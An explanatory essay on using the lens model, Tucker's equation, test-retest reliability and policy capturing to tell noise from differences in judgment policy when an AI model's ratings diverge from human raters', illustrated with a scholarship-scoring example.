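# Telling noise from different values when an AI model and human raters disagree

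## What can a disagreement between a model and a human rater consist of?

An AI language model can grade essays, rank job applicants or rate how harmful a message is, but its ratings rarely match exactly those of people doing the same work. Part of the gap may be noise, since neither people nor models always answer the same question the same way twice. Another part may be a consistent difference in what the two raters consider important. Psychologists have worked since the 1950s on telling these apart in human judges, and their methods don't require both raters to be human.

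Suppose a foundation has 100 scholarship applications, each with the applicant's school grades, family income, a teacher's reference and a short essay. A model and an experienced staff member each score every application from 0 to 100 without seeing the other's scores. The model gives application 37 a score of 74 and the staff member gives it 58, and gaps of that size occur throughout the set. What could explain the 16-point difference?

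The model may simply give higher scores. If it scores every file about sixteen points higher than she does, they rank the applicants in the same order and differ only in *severity*, a rater's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others on all cases. This difference matters a great deal if the foundation funds everyone who scores above 60, but has no effect if it funds the twenty best applicants.

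Or the model and the human may weigh the cues in a file differently. A *cue* is a piece of information about a case that a rater can use, such as grades or income. The applicant in file 37 has top grades and well-off parents, so a rater that gives more weight to grades will rate the file higher than one that gives more weight to need. If the applicant is poor and has middling grades, the rater that gives more weight to need will give the higher rating.

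Even if the staff member and the model give each cue the same weight, they may use the cues differently. She may treat all grades above a certain level as good enough, whereas every extra mark raises the model's score. She may reject anyone with a bad reference, regardless of the rest of the file, while the model lets good grades make up for it. One of them may also use a cue that the other doesn't. She knows that the school in file 37 marks generously, but the model may not have that information. The model may give points for the length of the essay, which she ignores.

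All of these differences would remain if both raters went through the pile again next month. *Occasion noise* would change, because it is the variation in one rater's answers to the same case from one occasion to the next. The staff member may have reached file 37 at the end of a long afternoon, and on a fresh morning she would have given it 66. A language model does not get tired, but it usually picks its words at random according to their probabilities, so a second run on the same file may also return a different score. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*, based on an interview with the psychologist, gives the example of a fingerprint analyst who sees only the print and declares a match on one occasion but calls the same print inconclusive on another. *Test-retest reliability* measures how free a rater is from occasion noise. The rater judges the same cases on two independent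 occasions, and the researcher checks how closely the two sets of judgments correspond.

### The lens model

The standard picture for sorting out these possibilities is the *lens model*, which comes from Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception. Dhami and Mumpower (2018) trace its history in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*. Brunswik held that people usually want to know something they cannot observe directly, so they infer it from several cues, none of them fully dependable. His diagram has the hidden fact on the left, the judgment on the right, and the cues in a column between them. Lines spread from the fact to the cues and meet again at the judgment, like light passing through a lens. The lines on the left show how well each cue indicates the fact, and those on the right show how much the rater relies on it.

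The right-hand side of the drawing shows the rater's *judgment policy*, the stable rule by which the rater turns cues into judgments, including how much weight each cue gets. A policy describes behaviour, and the rater need not be aware of it or able to put it into words. We can therefore describe a model's policy without assuming anything about what goes on inside the model.

Kenneth Hammond, a student of Brunswik's, extended the lens from perception to clinical judgment in 1955. He drew on two studies, only one of which had the left-hand side of the lens, a record of the right answer. In that study, ten clinicians estimated the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The patients had also taken an IQ test, so Hammond could compare how each clinician used the cues with how the cues actually related to IQ. In the other study, clinicians judged from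 psychological test results how patients would respond to surgical anaesthesia. Hammond had no record of the right answer, but he could still compare a medical doctor's policy with a psychologist's. A model and a person who score scholarship files are usually in this second position, where their judgments from the same cues can be compared with each other but not with a right answer.

For a lens model with two raters, Dhami and Mumpower identify four primary sources of disagreement. The raters may give the cues different weights. They may differ over how a cue bears on the judgment, as when one of them ignores differences in grades above a certain level. They may combine the cues by different rules, as when one of them lets a bad reference decide the outcome regardless of the other cues. One or both may also apply their policy inconsistently.

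Two items from the scholarship case do not fit this list neatly. The first is a cue that only one rater uses. It can be treated as a cue with a weight of zero for the other rater, but only if the researcher has recorded it. What the staff member knows about the school is not in the file, so anyone who studies her scores from the files alone will see unexplained variation that looks like noise, even though she would repeat it if she scored the files again. The second is severity, which is missing from the list for a technical reason. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *“Noise” and Social Judgment Theory*, point out that the lens model equation, the formula that splits agreement into its parts, uses correlations, which are unaffected by a difference between two raters' averages, so severity has to be checked separately.

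### Disagreement in principle and in practice

In 1965, Hammond proposed that two parties can be in conflict for purely cognitive reasons, even when their interests don't clash. *Evolution of the interpersonal conflict paradigm* (Dhami and Olsson, 2008) describes his theory that people who judge the same cases may disagree *in principle*, because they have different policies, or *in practice*, because they apply their policies inconsistently. Since either can occur without the other, people with different policies may appear to agree, and people with the same policy may appear to disagree. Dhami and Olsson take their names for these two misleading cases from a 1985 paper by Hammond and Janet Grassia.

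*False disagreement* is disagreement in practice between raters who agree in principle. Say the model and the staff member both weight need twice as heavily as grades. On Monday she gives file 52 a score of 61 and the model gives it 70. On Thursday, when neither can see Monday's scores, she gives it 69 and the model gives it 62. Discussing how much need should count wouldn't help, because they already agree on that.

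In the standard experiment of Hammond's school, two people first learn separately to judge a task, each with a different policy, and do not know that their policies differ. The researcher then brings them together. On each new case, they judge separately, share their answers, talk until they agree on a joint answer, and then judge again in private. Berndt Brehmer reviewed the early experiments in 1976 and found that the two people's policies grew more alike, but their disagreement hardly shrank. They dropped their old policies faster than they took up new ones, so their judgments became less consistent. The disagreement came from different policies at first and from this inconsistency later, and the participants had no easy way to notice the change.

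*False agreement* is the reverse, where the judgments match even though the policies differ. Suppose nearly all the pupils with good grades in this year's pile also have warm references. The model scores almost entirely by grades and the staff member almost entirely by references, so their scores are close across all 100 files. Next year the foundation accepts applications from a large school where the teachers write the same two lines about everyone. The scores then diverge, though neither rater's policy has changed.

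Dhami and Olsson attribute false agreement to inconsistency, whereas Dhami and Mumpower, drawing on a 1974 experiment by Mumpower and Hammond, attribute it to correlated cues, as in the example. Both can produce false agreement, but correlated cues are more worrying. Inconsistency may lead two raters to the same score on one file by chance, but it is a poor explanation of close agreement over a hundred files, because independent noise in two sets of scores tends to make them differ. Correlated cues can sustain false agreement for as long as the cases come from the same source. A foundation that tested its model only on last year's files and found a good match with the staff would risk mistaking this kind of false agreement for real agreement.

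Researchers dispute how much of this should be called "noise". In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word for all unwanted variability between judgments that ought to be the same. They cite a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two judges picked at random differed by three and a half. They divide this variability into level noise (another name for severity), occasion noise, and pattern noise, which arises when, for example, one judge is harder on repeat offenders and another on those who pick vulnerable victims. Doherty and colleagues object to treating stable pattern noise as noise. In Hammond's tradition, it is a judge's policy, and differences in policy often rest on "honest differences of opinion".

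*Noise* comes close to this view, since it acknowledges that pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes. The disagreement is about whether the variability is unwanted, and for an insurance company or a court it may well be. When comparing a model with a person, the narrower usage is safer, because calling a steady difference in how the two weigh the evidence "noise" assumes that nobody needs to look at it. Calling it a difference in values would also be premature. Doherty and colleagues trace a judge's policy to training and experience as well as to goals and values, and Dhami and Olsson cite a 1996 paper by Mumpower and Thomas Stewart that lists poor feedback and missing information among the causes of disagreement.

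### What an agreement figure leaves out

Nobody can tell from file 37 alone which kind of disagreement it contains. As Kahneman told The Conversation, "we cannot identify noise in a particular judgement"; it shows only in sets of judgments. The usual summary of a set is the agreement rate, which is the share of cases on which two raters give the same verdict, or Cohen's kappa, which corrects that rate for chance agreement. To calculate kappa, we first work out how often the raters would agree if each guessed at their own usual rate of yes and no. We then divide their actual improvement over that level by the largest improvement possible. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agreed only as often as they would by guessing.

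Neither figure separates the causes of disagreement. For example, three foundations might each have 100 files, which the raters now mark only "fund" or "reject". At the first, the model and the person rank the files identically, but the model is stricter. At the second, they are equally strict but weigh grades and need differently, so they disagree on 20 files. At the third, they share one policy and are sure about 60 files, of which they fund half. The other 40 are so close to the line that each rater is effectively tossing a coin, so they disagree on about 20 of them.

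| | Different severity | Different weights | Occasion noise (expected counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model funds | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Person funds | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the model funds | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the person funds | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The agreement rate is the same at every foundation, and kappa is nearly the same. The counts show the model's severity at the first foundation, where it funds 40 files and the person funds 60. The counts are identical at the second and third foundations, so telling those two apart would require further evidence, such as a second round of judgments on the same files or a look at what the disputed files have in common.

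Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, used medical diagnosis to argue that one cannot identify the process behind a kappa value without much more information, because many different processes can produce the same value. In one of his hypothetical clinics, 80 percent of the ill patients and 80 percent of the healthy ones are clear-cut cases. Every diagnostician gets these right and guesses on the rest, and kappa is 0.80. In another, no case is clear-cut, and each diagnostician has an 80 percent chance of being right about any patient. Kappa is then between 0.17 and 0.36, depending on how common the disorder is among the patients. His calculations assume that all the diagnosticians respond to symptoms in the same way, so even a kappa of 0.17, which most readers would take for a deep difference of opinion, can arise without any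 difference in policy.

Separating the causes matters because they call for different remedies. Sibony and Sunstein recommend averaging several judgments to reduce noise, and this works against occasion noise. If both raters at the third foundation scored each borderline file twenty times, their averages would settle near the same point, close to the funding line, and they would have little left to dispute. At the second foundation, the same exercise would make the scores steadier, but the raters would still disagree about the same 20 files. Averaging across different raters, as when a hospital asks five or six doctors, blends their policies along with their noise and may produce a policy that none of the doctors holds.

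People can also misread a disagreement they cannot explain. Doherty and colleagues quote Brehmer's warning that people who find no system in an opponent's judgments will look for a motive instead, and tend to settle on a sinister one. Someone reading the model's odder scores could similarly conclude that it is biased against applicants from small towns, when a second run would have scored them differently. The opposite mistake is to dismiss as random a weighting that the model will apply to every file it scores.

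People often call a model "miscalibrated" when its scores differ from the staff's, which presupposes a standard on the left side of the lens. For a weather forecaster, the standard is whether it rains, and she is miscalibrated if it rains on only half of the days to which she gave an 80 percent chance of rain. If the foundation wants to pick the applicants who will finish their degrees, graduation records will eventually provide the standard. No record can provide one if the foundation wants to reward the most deserving, and whether a difference in policy is an error then depends on a judgment about what ought to count. Researchers without a right answer to compare with have sometimes used expert judgments instead, as Dhami and Mumpower note, and the foundation may likewise decide that the model should score as its staff do. It will then count every departure from the staff member's scores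 as the model's mistake, including those caused by her long afternoon.

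## How does the lens model equation separate different weights from inconsistency?

The foundation can measure the overall gap between the model's scores and the staff member's by squaring the difference on each file and averaging the squares. Whatever the scores are, that average splits exactly into three parts:

mean squared difference = (difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)² + 2·SD_M·SD_H·(1 − r)

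M stands for the model, H for the human rater and SD for the standard deviation, which measures how widely a rater's scores spread around their mean. Agreement, *r*, is the correlation between the model's scores and the human's. It is 1 when the two sets of scores have a perfect, rising straight-line relationship and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship.

The average square of any list of numbers equals the square of their mean plus their variance, which is the square of their standard deviation. For the differences M − H, the mean is the difference in means, and its square is the first part. The variance is SD_M² + SD_H² − 2·r·SD_M·SD_H. Subtracting 2·SD_M·SD_H from the first two terms gives (SD_M − SD_H)², and adding it back to the third gives 2·SD_M·SD_H·(1 − r).

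Suppose the model's scores average 66 with a standard deviation of 12, the staff member's scores average 58 with a standard deviation of 15, and r is 0.504. The three parts are then 64, 9 and about 179. They add up to about 252, and the square root of that is just under 16 points.

The first part is severity, and the second is a difference in how much of the scale each rater uses. The foundation can remove both by shifting and stretching the model's scores until their mean and standard deviation match hers. This reduces the typical gap only from 15.9 points to 14.9, because stretching the scores also enlarges the third part, from 179 to 223. All of the remaining gap depends on r.

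### Splitting the agreement

In 1964 the psychometrician Ledyard Tucker published the formula that splits r in its turn. He was reworking an equation by Hammond and his colleagues, who wanted to explain how accurate a judge is, so his two sides were a person's judgments and the right answers. With a second rater in place of the right answers, the *lens model equation* becomes:

r = G·R_M·R_H + C·√(1 − R_M²)·√(1 − R_H²)

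To derive the equation, we first put both raters' scores on a common scale by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. This does not change r, but it gives both sets of scores a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so r is the average, over all the files, of the model's score times the person's.

Next, run a regression for each rater on the same cues. A regression finds the weights that predict the rater's scores from the cues as closely as possible, and it divides every score into a predicted part, P, and a leftover part, E. The product of the two raters' scores on a file is therefore

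(P_M + E_M)·(P_H + E_H) = P_M·P_H + P_M·E_H + E_M·P_H + E_M·E_H

Averaged over the files, the two middle products are zero. If the leftover part of the staff member's scores still rose with grades, a larger weight on grades would have predicted her scores better, and the regression would have produced that weight. Her leftovers are therefore uncorrelated with every cue, and so with the model's predicted scores, which are a weighted sum of the same cues.

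Two products remain, and the average of each is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. *Policy similarity*, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predicted scores. *Consistency*, R, is the correlation between a rater's actual and predicted scores. On the common scale, R is also the standard deviation of the predicted scores, so their variance is R² and the variance of the leftovers is 1 − R². The first product therefore averages G·R_M·R_H. If C is the correlation between the two sets of leftovers, the second product averages C·√(1 − R_M²)·√(1 − R_H²). Adding the two averages gives Tucker's equation.

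The equation doesn't depend on either rater thinking by adding up weighted cues. It is exact for any two sets of scores, as long as both regressions use the same files and the same cues. If the regressions use different cues, the middle products may not be zero. Stewart's *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* extends the formula to cover that case.

C, the hardest term to interpret, picks up whatever the two raters share beyond the fitted weights. If the model and the staff member both reward a well-written essay and the researcher has not recorded essay quality, both sets of leftovers will be high on the same files and C will be positive. C will also be positive if they both reject anyone with a bad reference, since a straight-line weight can't represent a veto. C is negative if one of them rewards something unrecorded that the other penalizes.

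A C near zero is less informative. Dhami and Olsson point out that it may mean the raters have different policies that the regression missed, or that one of them has hardly any unexplained variation to correlate with. It may also mean that the unexplained variation is noise, since there is no reason for one rater's lapses to coincide with the other's.

Researchers often drop the second half of the equation, as Doherty and colleagues do, arguing that it is usually small. Dropping it is safer when R is high. A C of 0.30 adds only 0.03 to two raters' agreement when both have an R of 0.95, but about 0.15 when both are near 0.70. The term therefore matters most for raters who look inconsistent, whom the analysis is meant to explain.

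### Two cases with the same agreement

When C is zero, agreement is the product of three numbers, and quite different sets can give the same product. Agreement is 0.504 in both of the following cases.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Policy similarity, G | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Person's consistency, R_H | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Model's consistency, R_M | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, r | 0.504 | 0.504 |
| Agreement if the model followed its fitted policy exactly | 0.70 | 0.56 |
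| Agreement if the person followed hers exactly | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Agreement if both did | 1.00 | 0.80 |

In case A, the two fitted policies are the same, so the whole shortfall in agreement comes from scores that deviate from them. In case B, the model's scores follow its policy closely, but that policy differs from the human rater's, so agreement cannot exceed 0.80 however consistent the scores become.

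The 0.80 can come from a simple difference in weights. Suppose the files contain two recorded cues, need and grades, and that these are uncorrelated. The staff member gives need a weight of 0.8 and grades a weight of 0.6, while the model gives need 0.28 and grades 0.96. Within each pair the squares add up to 1, and when that is so and the cues are uncorrelated, G is the sum of the products:

G = (0.8 × 0.28) + (0.6 × 0.96) = 0.224 + 0.576 = 0.80

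G depends only on the ratio between a rater's weights, so it doesn't matter that the weights in the actual regressions are smaller by a factor of R.

These two raters have opposite priorities, even though their predicted scores correlate at 0.80. Need accounts for 64 percent of the variance in her predicted scores and 8 percent of the variance in the model's. For an applicant whose need is one standard deviation above average and whose grades are one below, her policy predicts a score of +0.2, slightly above average, and the model's predicts −0.68, well below average.

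G also depends on which files the raters score. If need and grades had a correlation of 0.5 in the pile, the same two pairs of weights would give a G of 0.93, because an applicant who did well on one cue would usually do well on the other. With a correlation of −0.5, G would be 0.54. The false agreement that correlated cues produce therefore appears in the equation as a higher G, and a G from one set of cases may not hold for another. With a single recorded cue, G must be 1 or −1, however else the raters differ.

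### Why a low R does not prove noise

R measures how well a particular set of weights on a particular list of cues reproduces a rater's scores, so it can be low even for a perfectly consistent rater. The last three rows of the table are based on the assumption that a rater could match the fitted policy more closely by being more careful, which is true only if the difference is noise.

Suppose a rater gives a high score whenever need and grades are both above average or both below it, and a low score otherwise. Across a balanced set of cases, neither cue alone is related to the scores, so the regression gives both a weight of zero and R is zero, even though the rater would give exactly the same scores next month. Real raters are less extreme, but rejecting anyone with bad references or responding to an unrecorded cue also lowers R without making the rater inconsistent. Kaufmann, Adelman and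 colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik’s Lens Model*, add that when a rater combines cues by some rule other than addition, it may be impossible to say how much a single cue matters.

What separates this from noise is a second round of judgments. Think of each score as a stable part, which the rater would repeat, plus a random part that is new on every occasion. If the random parts on two occasions are independent, only the stable part can make the two sets of scores correlate, so test-retest reliability, ρ, equals the stable part's share of the variance. (It needs no squaring, unlike R, because both sets of scores contain noise.) The fitted policy lies within the stable part, since the cues on a file do not change between occasions. A rater's variance therefore has three shares:

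- R², the captured policy, which the fitted weights reproduce
- ρ − R², the *uncaptured policy*, which the rater repeats but the weights miss
- 1 − ρ, the occasion noise

In case A the model's R was 0.72, so the weights capture about 52 percent of the variance in its ratings. The makeup of the other 48 percent depends on ρ.

| Share of the model's variance in case A | If ρ_M = 0.52 | If ρ_M = 0.95 |
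|---|---|---|
| Captured policy | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Uncaptured policy | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| Occasion noise | 0.48 | 0.05 |

If ρ is 0.52, the unexplained part is noise. If ρ is 0.95, about nine-tenths of it is policy, meaning that the model has a rule that the staff member does not share and the researcher has not found. G is still 1.00 because it compares only the captured parts. Averaging many runs of the model would raise its agreement with the staff member from 0.504 to about 0.70 in the first case, but only to 0.52 in the second.

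Doherty and colleagues treat the question as simpler than this. In their comparison of Hammond's tradition with *Noise*, they say that 1 − R² can serve as an estimate of occasion noise. The three shares show when it can: only when ρ equals R², so that the weights capture everything repeatable. Otherwise 1 − R² overstates the noise. It is best read as a ceiling, since occasion noise can be anything from zero up to 1 − R². A high R is therefore more informative than a low one. The model in case B has an R of 0.90, so at least 81 percent of its variance is repeatable, and nobody needs a second run to know that its noise is modest. (This assumes enough files to estimate the weights properly. With many cues and few files, a regression also fits some of the noise, and R comes out too high.)

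They also match a judge's systematic variance to what *Noise* calls stable pattern noise, but this match is also loose. Stable pattern noise covers only a judge's departures from the other judges, whereas a judge's systematic variance includes everything on which they all agree. A staff member who scores strong applicants above weak ones, as anybody would, adds to systematic variance but not to pattern noise.

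In a 1976 study described by Doherty and colleagues, Roose and Doherty asked 16 managers of insurance agencies to judge 200 profiles drawn from the company's case files, each containing 66 cues. When they tested the fitted weights on files they had held back, R ranged from 0.45 to 0.70 across the managers. By 1 − R², the weights left between 51 and 80 percent of the variance in each manager's judgments unexplained. How much of that variance was noise can't be determined from these figures, because they don't measure whether a manager would have judged the same file differently a month later. Averaging the managers' judgments produced a composite with an R of 0.74, higher than any individual's. This doesn't show that the unexplained variance was noise either, because averaging across people cancels the rules particular to each manager as well as their lapses.

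In a study published in 1978, the same two researchers included the missing measure of reliability. They asked 42 members of a university's faculty to assign ranks and salaries to 175 profiles of colleagues, 25 of which were repeats. Adding a couple of dozen repeats takes little extra work, and without them nobody can separate inconsistency from whatever else contributes to 1 − R².

### How consistent are human judges?

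The broadest source for typical values of R is a meta-analysis by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), *Determinants of linear judgment*. They pooled 78 papers from 1954 to 2006, covering 259 judgment tasks in which an average of 19 people made 88 judgments each. The 2008 version in *Psychological Bulletin*, published under the same title, uses a revised set of 249 tasks.

| 2007 data | Mean G | Mean R of the judges | Mean C |
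|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Laboratory studies | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Field studies | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Novices | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.03 |
| Experts | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The G in this table compares a judge's policy with the best weights for predicting the right answer. Karelaia and Hogarth left out the experiments on conflict between two people, so their G can't be used to estimate how similar two raters' policies usually are. Their values of R still apply, because R depends on only one rater. The judgments of two typical people, with an R of 0.80 each and identical fitted policies, would correlate at only 0.64 if C were zero. A foundation that found a correlation of 0.64 between its model and its staff therefore couldn't conclude from that figure alone that their priorities differ.

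An average R of 0.80 leaves roughly a third of the variance unexplained. The same meta-analysis gives mixed evidence about what makes up this remainder.

*Bootstrapping* here means replacing a judge with the judge's own fitted weights. The weights apply the judge's policy without lapses, but they also discard anything the judge knew that the regression missed. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated a mean correlation with the right answers of 0.64 for the weights and 0.55 for the judges themselves. They concluded that the gain from removing inconsistency generally outweighs the loss of idiosyncratic knowledge. This fits the view that what the weights leave unexplained is mostly noise, but does not establish it, because some of it could be repeatable habits. If a judge always gives extra credit for long essays, and length has nothing to do with the right answer, discarding that habit will improve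 accuracy just as discarding noise would. Karelaia and Hogarth also note that a proper test of bootstrapping needs fresh cases, which their summary figures could not supply.

The values of C suggest otherwise. Noise can correlate with the right answers only by chance, so a C above zero shows that some of what the linear model of the judge leaves unexplained is real policy. C averaged 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, and bootstrapping had almost no advantage over experts' own judgments. C averaged 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or work out the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take this second difference as a sign that judges used information the investigators had left out.

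These correlations are small and set only a low minimum for the uncaptured policy. If noise is independent, at least C² of a judge's unexplained variance must be repeatable, which is about 3 percent for a C of 0.17. The true share could be far higher, because a stable habit unrelated to the right answer does not raise C. The overall average of 0.05 is probably also too low, because many experimental papers gave no value for C and the meta-analysis counted these as zero. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* also criticizes earlier syntheses for not correcting properly for measurement error.

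Treating 1 − R² as noise is therefore most defensible in a laboratory task with two or three numerical cues, where there is little for the regression to miss, and least defensible for an expert who works from a full file. A language model that reads whole essays is closer to the expert, because the text contains many cues that no researcher has listed.

### What happened when Brehmer's pairs tried to agree

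Researchers can also use the equation to track G and R separately while two people try to settle a disagreement, as Brehmer did in his conflict experiments. The experimenter chose the policy each person was trained to use, so the disagreement certainly began as one of principle. Dhami and Olsson explain that the problems a pair faced together matched neither person's training. The experimenter measured conflict by comparing the judgments the two people stated before negotiating, and in many versions ended each problem by revealing the correct answer.

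In experiments that Brehmer published from 1969 onwards, G rose over the course of the session, R fell, and conflict changed little. In an invented example, a pair starts with a G of 0.20 and an R of 0.95 each, so their agreement is 0.20 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.18. Later, G has risen to 0.80 but each person's R has fallen to 0.55, so their agreement is 0.80 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 0.24. Their policies have become much more alike, but their agreement has risen only slightly because the equation multiplies the two values of R together, which compounds the effect of both people's inconsistency. In a passage of his 1976 review that Doherty and colleagues quote, Brehmer blamed inconsistency for the pairs' failure to reach lasting agreement.

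Later experiments varied the task. When even the best use of the cues predicted the correct answer poorly, pairs agreed less because they were less consistent, not because their policies differed more. Results were similar when a cue had a curved relationship to the answer. When the cues were correlated with each other, pairs agreed more even though they had changed their policies less, as expected, because correlated cues raise G.

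The caution about low R also applies to this falling R, because learning can lower R without adding noise. If a participant's weights shift steadily over a block of problems and the researcher fits one set of weights to the whole block, the shift will appear as unexplained variation even though it isn't random. Brehmer's explanation, that people let go of an old policy faster than they take up a new one, describes this kind of transition. The pair would still disagree, but the remedy might be more time rather than greater care.

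The design may also have reduced agreement. McCarthy (1977), in *Some Situational Factors Improving Cognitive Conflict Reduction and Interpersonal Understanding*, pointed to two constraints: the pair had to reach a consensus, and they learned the correct answer after each problem. He attributed the small reduction in conflict partly to that feedback. This is plausible because in an uncertain task the correct answer often differs from what even the best policy would predict, so someone who adjusts after every answer is partly responding to noise. Karelaia and Hogarth found no sign that this sort of feedback helped people learn, and they cite a 1973 experiment by Hammond and two colleagues in which it did harm. Brehmer himself found that pairs without feedback could compromise, which reduced their conflict.

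Brehmer's results therefore apply only partly to the foundation. Its staff member has no correct answers to match, so she may adapt to the model's scores more smoothly than his participants adapted to each other. But if she sees the model's scores, tries to take them into account and still disagrees with it as often as before, the unchanged agreement does not show that she kept her old weights. They may have moved closer to the model's while her R_H fell.

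Some of the laboratory findings held for people with real stakes in a dispute. After a bitter three-month strike at the Dow Chemical Company in 1971, Balke, Hammond and Meyer persuaded union and management negotiators to re-enact the talks. Six of them, in three opposing pairs, rated 25 possible contracts that varied on four issues, such as the wage increase and the number of strikers to be recalled. After years of bargaining, the negotiators were confident that they understood their counterparts' policies, but they were mistaken. The weights they reported for themselves also did not match very closely the weights the researchers recovered from their ratings.

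## How are a rater's weights recovered from its judgments?

Both G and R depend on weights that cannot be observed directly. Researchers usually estimate them by *policy capturing*, which means collecting a rater's judgments of many cases with known cues and regressing the judgments on those cues. Market researchers and political scientists do much the same under the name *conjoint analysis*. *Best Practice Recommendations for Designing and Implementing Experimental Vignette Methodology Studies* (Aguinis and Bradley, 2014) treats the two as one method.

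### Building the cases

The researcher must decide beforehand which cues to record, because a regression cannot give a weight to a cue that is not in the data. Aguinis and Bradley therefore consider the method less suitable when there is little theory about which cues matter. The foundation could start with what its staff say they look for. It should also record features that nobody would give as a reason, such as essay length, since either rater may respond to them.

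It could then invent applicants whose cues vary independently. In a 2014 study that Aguinis and Bradley describe, Skarlicki and Turner had people rate 32 fictional job applicants who differed on five characteristics, each with two possible values, which makes 32 possible combinations. When every combination appears once, no cue is correlated with any other, so the effect of each is easy to separate. Aguinis and Bradley cite Karren and Barringer's 2002 review of policy capturing for this advantage.

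Invented cases with uncorrelated cues include some implausible combinations, like a pupil with top marks in everything whose teacher calls her lazy and slow. The alternative is to use real files, or invented ones with realistic values, and accept that the cues will be correlated. Uncorrelated cues are especially useful for comparing a model with a person, because only cases that separate the cues can expose false agreement. But a rater may treat an odd file differently from a real one, so the foundation should check the weights on real files too.

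Ten cues with two values each make 1,024 combinations, so most studies use only a selection. *Experimental Vignette Studies in Survey Research* explains that a random selection will mix up some effects with others by chance. The analysis then has to assume that there are no interactions, meaning that the effect of one cue does not depend on another. A staff member who rejects anyone with a bad reference breaks that assumption, because grades then stop mattering to her. A planned selection lets the researcher choose which interactions to keep separate from other effects.

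### How many cases, and how many repeats

The precision of a weight depends on the number of cases, m, the number of cues, k, and how far the cues overlap. With cues and judgments on a common scale, the standard error of a weight is:

√[(1 − R²) / ((1 − R_X²)·(m − k − 1))]

Here R_X² is the share of the cue's variance that the other cues predict. For a rater with an R of 0.80 and six uncorrelated cues, the standard error is 0.125 with 30 cases and 0.066 with 90. If the cue correlates at 0.8 with one of the others, R_X² is 0.64 and the standard error with 90 cases rises to 0.11, about the same as 37 cases would give with uncorrelated cues.

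Aguinis and Bradley recommend at least five cases per cue. With six cues that makes 30 cases, and each weight could then easily be off by 0.25 in either direction, even though no weight can exceed 0.8. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, reports that Stewart set a minimum of 50 cases for four to ten uncorrelated cues and that Cooksey thought 80 or 90 closer to the ideal. People can usually make 40 to 75 such judgments in an hour, but a model can judge thousands of cases, so the human's weights will normally be less certain than the model's.

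Too few cases can also make a rater seem to ignore cues. Beckstead gives the example of a 1978 study by Phelps and Shanteau, in which seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of young sows. When the judges made 128 judgments from written descriptions, an average of 10.1 of the 11 cues had statistically significant weights. When they made only 16 judgments from photographs, the average fell to 0.9. Phelps and Shanteau attributed the drop to correlations among the animals' features. Beckstead recalculated the effect sizes and found that for four of the seven judges, the typical cue was more strongly related to the judgments from photographs than to those from descriptions. The judges were probably still using the cues, but with only 16 judgments, a researcher had little chance of detecting it.

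Some cases should appear twice, because measuring test-retest reliability, ρ, requires repeats. Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues (2021), in *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique*, found that only 164 of 955 studies reported it, with an average of 0.78. Combined with Karelaia and Hogarth's average R of 0.80, this would split a typical person's variance into 64 percent captured policy, 14 percent uncaptured policy and 22 percent occasion noise. The two averages come from different collections of studies, so the split is only a rough guide.

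The usual advice, which Aguinis and Bradley repeat, is to include four or five duplicates. That is enough for an average over many raters but not for judging one rater. If five repeated files give a correlation of 0.78, the 95 percent confidence interval is about −0.33 to 0.98. With 25 repeated files and the same correlation, it narrows to 0.56 to 0.90. For a model, the foundation can repeat every file.

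### Fitting the weights and testing them

The raw weight on a cue in a rater's regression is the expected change in the score for one more unit of that cue, such as one more grade point. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* argues that this is the best index of importance because it does not change with the correlations among the cues. However, raw weights on different cues can't be compared directly when the cues have different units, such as grade points and thousands of pounds of family income. To compare them, researchers usually multiply each raw weight by the spread of its cue, but the result then depends on how much the applicants vary on that cue.

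A regression produces weights even when a rater's scores are pure noise. If a rater scored 50 files at random, a regression on ten cues would still give an R of around 0.45. To guard against this, researchers can fit the weights on some files and use them to predict the rater's judgments of other files, which Beckstead regards as the true test of any model of a judge. When files are scarce, they can divide them into ten parts, predict each part from weights fitted to the other nine, and pool the predictions. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models recognize AI-written and deceptive text, reports R and G calculated this way.

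### When the cases are documents

Before a rater's weights can be estimated, someone has to code the essay and reference letter in each scholarship file as numerical cues. The weights can be no more accurate than that coding.

A language model can code the cues. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment*, had GPT-5.4-mini code 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on 45 yes-or-no cues, following a codebook based on the court's case law. They then compared the court's weights with those of several models. Cues can also be computed directly from the text, as Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) did in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* for 29,347 chatbot answers that 1,396 people had rated. Seven of their measures were designed to match qualities that the participants had been asked about, such as being "factual and informative". The other five included length.

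Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalized words to measure how informative an answer was, but this count had almost no relationship to how factual and informative participants thought the answers were. Length predicted those opinions better and also had the strongest influence on the ratings, with an increase of one standard deviation adding about 5.6 points out of 100. An analyst who had coded only the seven named qualities would have left the effect of length in the unexplained part of every rater's scores.

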